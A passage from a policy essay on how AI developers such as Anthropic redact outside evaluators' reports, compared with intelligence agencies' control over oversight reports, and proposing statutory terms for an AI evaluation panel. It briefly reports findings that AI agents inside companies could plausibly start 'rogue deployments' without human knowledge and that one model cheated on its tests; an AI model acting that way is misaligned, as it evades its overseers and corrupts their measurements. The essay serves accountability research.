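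METR has a good point, because nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public statement accurately reported Anthropic's best guess, but it was misleading about how close that guess was to the line and how seriously the company took the possibility that it had already crossed it. Readers also didn't see the qualification in Anthropic's favour, that it suspected its estimate was too high. Publishing the whole passage would have given them a fairer picture of the company's uncertainty.

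The difference had practical consequences. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not present this as METR's position, went further in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz. After reading the November assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, Cotra concluded that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. A company reporting a figure just under a limit has an obvious interest in which side the figure falls on.

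Anthropic's August statement and METR's headline estimate in November could both be true, because they are based on different comparisons. Anthropic compared the speed of research with AI to its speed without AI, while METR compared recent progress with progress in an earlier period, whatever the cause of the change. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI is multiplying it by roughly 1.7. This arithmetic is crude, partly because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in the earlier period.

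The terms also worked fairly well in this case. The private wording probably reached the public through METR's review, and if so, Anthropic could have removed it as non-public information and did not. The published criticism was specific and somewhat embarrassing. METR's May review of the same section in the February risk report had been just as direct.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

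Anthropic described its redactions in the November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In October, it had written more generally that it wanted to be publicly accountable, but that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information." Evaluators would therefore see the evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

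There is a respectable safety argument for the redactions. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. A detailed public account of which methods had doubled Anthropic's progress, and which obstacles remained, would have helped every competitor catch up and might have sped up the whole field. Confidentiality probably also made the investigation possible. A company that expected its training data to be published would have shown METR much less of it, and the public would then have had neither the evidence nor the conclusions. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but gave Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation, and accepted the cuts "if this is what it takes to get the report".

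Anthropic's argument that the redacted material could accelerate a competitor applies to almost any trade secret, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic cut a passage to protect the world or its market position. The timing makes this harder, because Anthropic was about to sell its shares to the public for the first time, and its forecasts for future models would have interested investors as well as rivals. The stated reason may be entirely sincere, but it seems stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. A description of a training method would help a competitor directly, whereas a rounded estimate of how much progress came from better methods would help less, and the public would learn a good deal from it.

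Cotra had objected to this kind of arrangement more generally in September, writing in a personal capacity. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that people were discussing how outsiders could "verify" and "audit" AI companies before anyone had worked out what a good audit involves. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on a test of its behaviour may only have learned to do well on such tests. Cotra concluded that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on "opaque judgment".

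This objection applies with some force to METR's assessment. People can usually rely on a financial auditor's signature without seeing the accounts, because auditors follow published standards and many other auditors could repeat the work. METR had no agreed method for making its estimate, and it found the evidence ambiguous. Criticism from other researchers would improve its methods, but they can criticise only what they can see. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, made a related point about METR's new access. EconoTimes summarised her as saying that evaluations also need expert evaluators and repeatable tests.

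METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal, and it disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies (Bot Mutiny). The second point matters because METR was the only outsider who could tell readers how much the redactions had removed.

Some people accepted that Anthropic should not publish everything but still wanted someone with public authority to read what it withheld. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz supported the idea. The first formal request on record came from Britain.

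### The request from the House of Commons

Liam Byrne, a British MP, wrote on 27 November to Pip White, who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland. He was writing on behalf of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which he chairs. The committee had opened an inquiry into AI on 30 September and questioned senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta two weeks later. Byrne asked for the unredacted report, or else the missing material in some other form, and for the basis of each redaction. He gave the company a week to reply (Faisal).

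Anthropic refused on the last day. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the report or the omitted material, because that material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

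The letter is open about the drawbacks of the redactions. Byrne had asked about each redaction, but the letter gives one explanation for all of them, and it puts commercial sensitivity first. The explanation METR quoted in November had mentioned only the danger of accelerating other developers, which sounds more like a concern for the public.

Anthropic's agreement with the conclusions makes them somewhat more credible, since its researchers have seen all the evidence and could have objected if METR had misread it. But it can't replace an independent check, because Anthropic had already been telling the public that AI was speeding up its work, and White's letter presented the findings as support for Amodei's call to slow the industry down.

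Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, with a narrower request for a copy in confidence. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

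Byrne's distinction between publishing the report and giving it to the committee exposes the weak point in White's letter, because a copy that stayed with the committee would not help Anthropic's rivals as publication would. Anthropic could still reply that copies leak, or that it would then have to do the same for legislatures elsewhere, though White raised neither problem in the letter. The committee would also need expert help to make sense of data that METR and Anthropic had trouble interpreting themselves. Byrne asked for the report by 11 December and did not threaten in his letter to compel the company to provide it.

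## Whether developer review repeats the agencies' control over publication

Byrne's committee could only ask for the text that Anthropic had removed. The Senate Intelligence Committee was in a stronger position when it argued with the CIA over its Iraq report in 2004, because it already had the full text and could threaten to publish it. But an agency's redactions bind most overseers by law, whereas Anthropic's bound METR only because METR had agreed to them.

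### Law and contract

An agency's control comes from Obama's order, which covers anyone with authorised access to the secret, so PCLOB can't bargain for the right to publish a Top Secret paragraph. Developers instead get their control from an agreement that an evaluator signs to get access, and the evaluator and developer can negotiate better terms next time.

METR's terms have improved a great deal. As it explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It also couldn't retrain GPT-4 to look for hidden abilities, and had no access to the version OpenAI released. By November 2026, it could publish its conclusions about Anthropic's research and tell readers what was missing.

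However, a contract can cover anything the two sides agree on. Obama's order lets officials keep information secret only if it falls into one of eight categories, and forbids them to do so to avoid embarrassment, while Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November assessment. Better terms for one project also don't automatically apply to others. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was still subject to a veto five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, because the work had begun before the announcement. Developers can therefore withhold more kinds of information than the agencies can, though the agencies' control is more permanent.

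### The cost of defying a cut

A PCLOB lawyer who published a classified paragraph could go to prison, while an evaluator who published confidential material would more likely be sued and lose access to the company. The difference matters most to someone who thinks the public urgently needs a warning. Suing an evaluator for revealing that a model was dangerous would also draw attention to the claim, although the developer might persuade a judge to block publication before the claim came out.

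Open defiance is rare, though, and the fear of losing access can affect much smaller decisions. In its spring 2026 report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that it had a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions because it needed good relationships with companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

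Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary good practice. The missing comparisons are a greater loss, because a legislator or customer would want to know whether one company controls its AI agents better than another. METR's account is also more direct evidence of self-restraint than most of the evidence about government overseers, which comes from people recalling events years later. Agencies can deter open defiance much better than developers can, but developers may be just as good at discouraging overseers from arguing over small points.

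### Access by law and access by invitation

PCLOB, inspectors general and congressional committees have legal rights to see an agency's files, while METR sees what a company agrees to show it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote that developers may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This is reasonable advice on testing, but it lets the developer decide when an outsider looks and how closely.

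In the spring pilot, METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before it had approved any of its non-public information for the report. Four companies finished, but if a fifth had joined and then left, METR could not have told readers. Anthropic's decision in the autumn to drop the check on its computing power is a milder example, because METR could report it.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors for asking questions it dislikes. Gyges also pointed to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Many of the 9/11 Commission's staff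 had similar ties to the national security agencies, but the commission's access did not depend on staying on good terms with those agencies.

This dependence can be worse when the developer also pays the evaluator. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside the company, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This pledge makes it more awkward for a company to refuse every evaluator, but the company could still replace one it found too critical.

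A legal right of access isn't secure either. The Pentagon withheld Hegseth's phone from its own inspector general, and President Trump left PCLOB without a quorum by firing three of its members. Anthropic can refuse to work with METR again, but it can't fire METR's staff or stop it from studying other companies. Even so, evaluators' dependence on developers gives developers their clearest advantage, because they can limit what an evaluator learns before there is a draft to redact.

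### Appeals

An overseer who loses an argument with an agency over publication can go to the interagency appeals panel, hope that a journalist sues, or give the text to a senator who could demand a committee vote. These routes are slow and often fail, and the full Senate has apparently never voted to publish. But each one lets someone outside the agency examine the decision.

An evaluator has only the appeals its contract provides, and the terms companies have made public provide almost none. In November, METR's remedy against Anthropic was to tell readers about the cuts. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep the company to its public mission. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post about the company's August report, the trust could have requested an outside review of that report but had not done so. Another reviewer might have found more problems but might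 not have had the power to restore a deleted paragraph.

Delay also does more damage to an AI evaluation than to a government oversight report. The inspectors general's report on the President's Surveillance Program was still worth reading when the public got it almost six years after it was finished. A six-year-old estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models would be mainly of historical interest. Government overseers have better ways to appeal than AI evaluators do, but giving evaluators the same appeals would achieve little unless the process were much faster.

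### Embarrassment and competition

Both agencies and developers have reason to hide their failures. A CIA officer who removes a paragraph may be protecting a source or the agency's reputation. Unlike the CIA, a developer also has commercial rivals that could copy its methods and take its customers.

The information an outsider needs to judge the danger is often a commercial secret. To work out whether AI is speeding up AI research, an outsider needs to know how much computing power the company uses and how its training methods have improved. Anthropic can therefore have an honest commercial reason to withhold the evidence even when it doesn't want to hide the risk.

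Competition also makes it harder to interpret what a company allows evaluators to publish. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before may have alarmed the public, but it may also have impressed investors. Letting METR publish this is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's openness than letting METR write that the company had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold. Developers have more reasons to cut material than agencies do, and outsiders will find it harder to tell which reason led to a cut.

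### Testing without permission

Anyone with an account can test a commercially available model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case about Claude Opus 4.6 in May, it could also rely on its own tests and months of public use. By contrast, nobody outside the government could have run XKEYSCORE to check PCLOB's description of it.

Companies still have some control over this testing. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, reviewed seven major AI companies' policies on outside evaluation. It noted that companies can restrict the accounts researchers need, and that many block requests or limit their models' functions in ways that stop researchers from finding safety problems.

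Testing a public model also reveals little about newer ones that a company is using internally. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compares the two using a chart from METR's November assessment. From late February to late September 2026, the best model available to most Anthropic employees scored an average of about five points higher on AECI, the company's benchmark index, than the best public one. Brinton proposed that AI companies use only released models in their own research, which would let outsiders test the same systems. Even then, outsiders with an account could not see how a company monitors its agents or divides its computing power. Public testing is a real alternative for studying dangers from what customers might do with a model, but it is poorly suited to dangers from what is happening inside the company.

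### The case that developers have more control

The argument for this view is that a developer can shape an inquiry at every stage, whereas an agency's power is mostly over publication. Suppose a company is bad at detecting misbehaviour by its AI agents. It invites an evaluator to study something else, such as research speed. When one of the evaluator's questions starts to expose the monitoring problem, the company withdraws access to the relevant data. It then redacts the most revealing facts the evaluator has already found, and the following year it hires a different evaluator. The company might do all this without breaking its contract.

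An agency head would find it much harder to do the same to an inspector general. The inspector general chooses the subject, and the few department heads who can stop an inquiry must explain why to Congress. Agencies can redact the final report, but members of Congress may still read the full version.

Gyges argued that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that presenting it as one looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach would lead to meaningful oversight. METR itself wrote that the spring pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

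### The case that developers have less control

Developers can't classify information as the agencies can, and they need customers, employees and legislators to trust them. If one company lets evaluators publish freely, rivals that refuse look worse. The CIA doesn't risk losing customers when the NSA is more open. A developer also owns most of its secrets and doesn't have to refer them to a dozen other organisations, so it can clear a report quickly. Anthropic took at most two weeks to review METR's November assessment, while some of PCLOB's reports waited years for clearance.

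Evaluators can also gain the right to describe what a company removed. METR accounted for every redaction important to its November conclusions. The Justice Department's inspector general gave readers of the Carter Page report one general explanation for all the cuts and didn't say whether any affected the findings.

Developers have let evaluators publish embarrassing material even when they could have stopped it. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR reported that the model cheated on its tests at a higher rate than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In October Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes to wording and method in response to the company's comments, but did not change its conclusions.

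*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) gave French readers an optimistic account of Anthropic's newer terms. According to its headline, the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing its main conclusions in November, but it could withhold most of METR's best evidence.

### How the two cases hold up

Anthropic cut the most from METR's November assessment, which it had no power to veto, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It could have vetoed METR's reviews in March, May and October, but the only cut METR reported from those was a passage reworded in March to reveal less. Access probably explains much of the difference. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team also saw extensive other non-public data, including far more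 that the company might want to keep secret. The number of redactions is therefore a bad measure of control, because an evaluator who has seen little confidential material has little that could be redacted.

Whether companies have a veto may still matter. METR published two of its most worrying conclusions under terms that gave companies no right to block the report. In the spring pilot, it found that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. In November, it judged that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its warning threshold. Nobody knows whether the companies would have blocked either conclusion if they could have.

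The evidence that companies compete for trust is mixed. Four accepted the pilot's terms, but OpenAI then kept its right to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access, then removed the evidence, citing the danger of helping other developers. Competition may encourage companies to take visible steps, such as giving evaluators desks and laptops, while making them more reluctant to publish the data.

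METR was free to describe the redactions, and Byrne asked for the missing evidence about three weeks after the assessment came out. He could hardly have done so if METR had kept quiet about the cuts. But Anthropic refused, whereas the CIA gave way on much of the Senate's Iraq report in 2004, perhaps because of the threat that the committee would publish anyway.

On balance, developers have so far had less control than agencies over whether an unwelcome conclusion reaches the public. Several of PCLOB's reports went unpublished for years, which is not known to have happened to any of METR's. But developers have more control over what an evaluator can investigate, and Anthropic's cuts in November show that developers can also keep most of the important evidence from readers.

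### One evaluator and a few companies

The judgment about unwelcome conclusions relies heavily on evidence from METR. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but most of the published detail about disputed text is about Anthropic and OpenAI. METR is funded by donations and writes unusually frank notes about the limits of its independence. A consulting firm paid by the developer might accept more cuts and tell readers less about them.

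Companies that invite evaluators are also probably more comfortable with scrutiny than those that don't. And an agreement could forbid an evaluator from even mentioning a report that the company had blocked.

Other parts of the comparison would hold even if METR's experience proved unusual. An evaluator without a legal right of access needs the company's permission to see its internal models. If the contract names nobody to hear an appeal, the evaluator has no appeal, however well the two sides get on.

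### A panel created by statute

A panel that Congress created could have a legal right to enter a company and see its records, which would remove the developers' greatest advantage. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that any expansion of its evaluation work would depend partly on whether governments required companies to give access.

A right of access would not determine what the panel could publish. PCLOB has had broad access to secret files but still needed the agencies' permission to quote from them. If a statute let the developer decide what counted as a trade secret, the panel would know more than METR but might be no more able to tell the public about it.

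Panel members would also face more personal risk. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, so a member who published material a company had cut could be prosecuted as well as fired. If the President could fire the panel's members, a company with allies in the White House might get a paragraph removed without having to persuade the panel.

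The government might also want to make cuts. A federal panel's report would be government-produced information, so officials could classify parts of it, such as details of how a model could help someone build a weapon, if those parts met the order's other tests. The panel would then need to clear its report with intelligence agencies as well as the company it had examined.

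## Terms that would limit a developer's control over a panel's report

A panel with a legal right to see a company's records would still need rules on what the company can remove from the panel's report. Nine terms would help, and a statute could impose them on every developer. An evaluator working under contract has to negotiate them with each company, preferably before starting work. The AI laws passed so far include very few of these terms, because they mostly govern what developers write about themselves.

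### What the AI laws cover

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires some developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). The law firm ZwillGen explains that developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the text of the bill, requires a developer to describe and justify each redaction as far as its reasons for secrecy allow. The developer must also keep the redacted text for five years.

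SB 53 requires large developers to disclose whether outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. But it doesn't give those evaluators a right to publish, and it doesn't limit what a developer can remove from their reports. A company could comply by naming an evaluator whose contract forbids it to publish anything.

The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to publish their safety protocols with "appropriate redactions" and show state officials the full text on request, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. A drafter could copy that rule, though it applied to the developer's own protocol, not to an outsider's report. The drafter would also need to check whether the amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026, and it closely tracks California's law in many respects,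 according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment left the core transparency requirements largely intact but cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Under the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories send full reports on their models to the EU's AI Office, which must keep them confidential. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. If the public needs a summary to assess or reduce serious risks, the company publishes one, but it can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards.

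The code calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and asks companies to include any available evaluators' reports in what they send to the AI Office. Companies should do this while leaving the evaluators in control of publishing their findings and respecting existing duties of confidentiality. An evaluator that has signed a contract like OpenAI's gains little from this, because the contract creates one of those existing duties.

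### The British and Canadian committees

Britain and Canada have more useful rules, although they concern intelligence agencies and leave the final say with the Prime Minister.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from the two Houses of Parliament, must send each report to the Prime Minister before giving it to Parliament under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*. The Prime Minister must consult the committee but can then exclude anything he or she considers damaging to the agencies' continuing work. The published report must state whether anything has been excluded. The committee can put the excluded material in a separate report to the Prime Minister.

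Canada's equivalent is a committee of parliamentarians. The *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (2017) lets the Prime Minister direct the committee to submit a revised report without certain kinds of information. The committee must label the new version as revised and indicate "the extent of, and the reasons for, the revisions". These rules apply to its annual reports and to most special reports on single subjects.

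### A closed list of grounds

Under a closed list, a company could remove information only on grounds that the charter names in advance. In November, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Canada's Prime Minister, for example, can remove only information that would injure national security, national defence or international relations, or that is legally privileged. The Canadian committee's chair told Parliament in 2021 that these were the only grounds and that embarrassment to a government did not qualify, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

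Anthropic has already accepted a list of this kind for METR's embedded team. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the company can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, privileged legal communications and information about model architectures. METR's November assessment came out three weeks later under the broader terms, perhaps because the work had begun in August. A panel's list should cover everything it publishes, so that the company can't choose broader terms for a more sensitive project.

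An AI panel's list could include trade secrets, personal data, privileged legal advice, and details that would help someone attack the company's systems or use a model to cause serious harm. It should leave out "commercial sensitivity", which is too broad. The company would then lose some privacy it could reasonably want. For instance, the launch date of a new product may not count as a trade secret, so a drafter might add a ground for launch dates that expires at the launch.

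Companies will be tempted to claim too much of a report as trade secrets. The charter can make this harder by requiring the company to show how a competitor could use the specific words it wants removed, and why vaguer wording would not prevent that. This requirement would not help with evidence the company never shows the panel.

### A written reason for each cut

An outsider can't challenge a particular cut if the company gives one explanation for all of them, as Anthropic did to the House of Commons committee. Canada's statute requires reasons in the published report. The British committee says, in an account GUARDINT reproduces, that agencies must "demonstrate clearly" how publication would do damage before it agrees to a redaction. The committee also tries to show readers where each cut was made.

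A developer should explain each cut it wants to the AI panel fully and in confidence, and the panel should print a short explanation beside the cut. The printed explanation will sometimes have to be vague, because a precise one would reveal the secret. Having to explain every cut also gives the developer a reason to ask for fewer, since it can explain the removal of three figures in an afternoon but will need much longer for 200 passages.

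A developer could evade a requirement to explain its cuts by pasting the same sentence beside each one. To prevent this, the charter could make a cut invalid unless the reason given refers to the passage in question. It should also treat rewording, such as METR's for Anthropic in March, as a cut.

### A deadline after which silence counts as consent

The British committee finished a report on Russia in March 2019. According to the Hansard Society's *Where is the Intelligence and Security Committee*, the committee had agreed the redactions with the agencies by 17 October, when it sent the report to the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, for final confirmation. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Russia report could have been published within an hour* (2019) explains that by convention he had ten days to object, twice as long as before 2010. The ten days passed without his approval, and Parliament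 dissolved in early November for a general election.

Johnson said a six-week review was normal. Dominic Grieve, the committee's chairman, replied, "This is invented." A source close to the committee told the Bureau that the six weeks included the time the committee itself needed to prepare a report for publication. Ministers maintained that the content needed careful scrutiny and that the delay was not unusual.

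The public got the report on 21 July 2020, nine months after Johnson received it. The government later said, in an answer to a parliamentary question recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office*, that the report belonged to the committee and that the reconstituted committee had published it. That was true, but the Prime Minister nominates the committee's members, so the government had a large part in deciding when a committee would exist to publish the report.

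The 2013 Act contains no deadline, and the convention did not allow the committee to publish once the ten days had passed. If silence had counted as consent, as it does under the US Senate's rule, the committee could have published in late October, before the election. Canada's Prime Minister must put the Canadian committee's report before each House within 30 days on which that House sits.

Fourteen days would be a reasonable limit for an AI company, since Anthropic took no longer than that over METR's November assessment. A company that missed one email could permanently lose a trade secret. A drafter can reduce that risk by having the panel deliver the draft to two named people and allowing one extension of a week. To prevent stalling, the fourteen days should start on delivery, even if the company complains that the draft is incomplete, and should restart only for passages that the panel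 later changes. The charter also needs to name someone who can publish a finished report if the panel has lost its quorum.

### A neutral person who decides disputes

Requiring a company to meet deadlines and give reasons has limited value if the company judges its own objections. In Britain and Canada, the Prime Minister decides what to redact, although he or she leads the government whose agencies the committee has examined. The chair of the Canadian committee compared its redaction process to the one the government uses for secrets in court cases. But in court cases a judge can weigh the harm of disclosure against the public interest, and nobody has that role for the committee's reports.

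A panel could appoint a retired judge, with a technical adviser, for a fixed term before any dispute arises. In its October update, Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and the same should apply here. The company would have to prove its case to the judge, who would ask whether the disputed passage falls within a listed ground and, if so, whether different wording would protect the secret while keeping the point.

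Companies would probably resist this term most, because it takes away their final say and lets another outsider see their secrets. They could also undermine it by disputing so many passages that the judge falls behind. The panel should be able to publish the undisputed passages while it waits. The disputed passages should stay out until the judge rules, even if the ruling is late, because nobody can undo a mistaken release.

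### A guaranteed right to publish conclusions

METR's contracts have not always protected its conclusions. Britain's 2013 Act does not protect the committee's conclusions either, since it lets the Prime Minister exclude "any matter" from its reports, which could include a conclusion.

The term "conclusion" is hard to define. It should cover the panel's judgment of how serious a risk is, whether the company's safeguards are adequate, whether its public statements are accurate, and how confident the panel is. A definition that is too narrow would let the company call an unwelcome judgment a confidential fact, and one that is too broad would let the panel reveal a training method by writing "we conclude that the company uses" it. The charter could require the panel to leave listed secrets out of its conclusions wherever it can, and let the judge decide whether a particular sentence is a judgment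 or a secret.

A company might then face a damaging conclusion that it can't rebut without revealing its own secrets. It should have the right to a fixed-length reply, printed with the report. The Pentagon's inspector general did much the same with the department's unsigned response to the Hegseth inquiry.

### A right to say whether the cuts mattered

METR already has the right to make a materiality statement. According to Сизов, it can also say publicly whether it considers a redaction by Anthropic justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Britain's statute requires its committee to say only whether anything is missing, so the committee could use the same sentence whether a report omits one street name or its main evidence.

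A panel should be required to state how each cut affected its report, because readers can't tell what it means if the panel says nothing. It could say that the cut had no effect on the conclusions, that it removed useful detail, or that it removed material a conclusion depends on. This would do the company little harm if its cuts are minor. If they are not, the statement will prompt questions from journalists and legislators, as METR's did.

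A company that can't change the statement may still try to influence it by hinting that a harsh one will affect the panel's access next year. A statutory right of access would remove most of that threat. If access depends on a contract, guaranteeing it for several years at a time would help. The company should be allowed to check the statement only for listed secrets.

### An unredacted copy for a regulator or legislature

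Anthropic could refuse to give the House of Commons committee METR's full report because nothing in METR's terms entitled the committee to a copy. The panel's charter should name who receives the full report and have the panel send it to them directly, on the day it publishes the redacted version.

Inspectors general in the United States send Congress fuller versions of some reports than the public sees. In California, companies send their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. Goodwin (2025) explains that the office or the attorney general may pass the incident reports to the legislature and the governor, but must consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. An AI panel could use these rules as a model for deciding who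 else can read its report.

The company's main risk is that the copy leaks or is released through a public records request. The statute should exempt the copy from such requests, and could require recipients to read it in a secure room. But if they can't take notes or bring an expert, they may learn very little from it. Recipients also have to be independent of whoever made the cuts. The British committee's separate report goes to the official who excluded the material, so it doesn't act as a check on that official.

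### Later release

If a redaction has no expiry date, the missing text may never be published. The 25 years that Obama's order allows for most classified material would be far too long for a panel's report. Eighteen months would be long enough for many benchmark scores and forecasts to lose their commercial value.

An exception for trade secrets, like the one in the OpenAI contract excerpt with a two-year limit, is reasonable for a training method that still gives the company an advantage. But companies could use it to renew every redaction indefinitely. A drafter could let the judge extend secrecy for a particular passage one year at a time, if the company gives a new reason each time. The panel or the regulator should hold the full text. Under SB 53, the developer holds what it redacts from its own documents, and the law doesn't set a date for publishing it.

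### What the panel may say if the company ends the engagement

The terms so far apply only if there is a report, but a company might silently withdraw before then, as METR's spring pilot allowed. Canada has a useful rule for this. The committee's annual report must include the number of times ministers blocked a review as injurious to national security and the number of times they refused the committee information. Parliament can then see whether obstruction is getting worse without learning any secrets.

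The terms could require an AI panel to announce the end of an engagement within five days and to say what it was examining, who ended the work and what reason they gave. The panel should also be free to publish any conclusions it has already reached, marked as incomplete, after the usual review for secrets.

Companies sometimes have innocent reasons for stopping, such as a security lapse by the evaluator, and the announcement could make a voluntary arrangement look like a scandal. A right of reply would help, but some companies might still decide not to invite an evaluator. Others could keep the contract in force while cancelling interviews and delaying data. The duty to announce should therefore also apply when a company substantially reduces the promised access or lets the contract expire before the work is finished.

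### A dispute over one figure

Suppose a company has said publicly that safety research gets a growing share of its computing power. A panel finds that the share fell from 11% to 4% in a year, and concludes that the statement was wrong. The company wants to remove both percentages.

The company has a motive to hide them, but also a real secret to protect. Its safety team mentioned in a published paper that it was using 4,000 chips. If that is 4% of the total, the company has 100,000 chips, which it has never told its competitors. The dispute might then go as follows.

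| Date | What happens | Term that applies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2027 | The panel delivers its draft to the company's two named contacts | The 14 days begin |
| 14 May | The company marks both percentages as trade secrets and explains the calculation with the chips. It also marks the conclusion, which it calls unfair | Closed list and written reasons |
| 17 May | The deadline passes, so the company can't mark anything else. The panel keeps its conclusion, because unfairness is not a listed ground. It offers to replace the percentages with "less than half the previous year's share" | Deadline and right to publish conclusions |
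| 19 May | The company rejects the new wording, and the panel refers the dispute to the judge | Neutral decision |
| 28 May | The judge rules that the exact percentages are trade secrets, but that the new wording reveals neither the percentages nor the total number of chips | Neutral decision |
| 2 June | The panel publishes the report with the new wording and the company's reply. It says that its conclusion depends on two figures it can't print. The regulator receives them the same day | Materiality statement and unredacted copy |
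| 2 December 2028 | The panel publishes the percentages, unless the judge has extended their secrecy | Later release |

The whole process takes 30 days. Under the terms of METR's November assessment, the company could have removed the percentages and the replacement wording on 14 May, and the panel could have told readers only that important evidence was missing. If the company had ended the engagement on 20 May instead, the panel would have had to announce the termination by 25 May and could still have published its conclusion.

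The judge's decision would be harder if competitors already knew that the previous year's figure was 11%. They could work out that less than half of that is below 5.5%, and so that the company had more than about 72,000 chips. The judge might then allow the panel to say only that the share "fell". Competitors could still infer that the total was above 36,000, but that would tell them much less, and "fell" is enough to show that the company's public statement was wrong.
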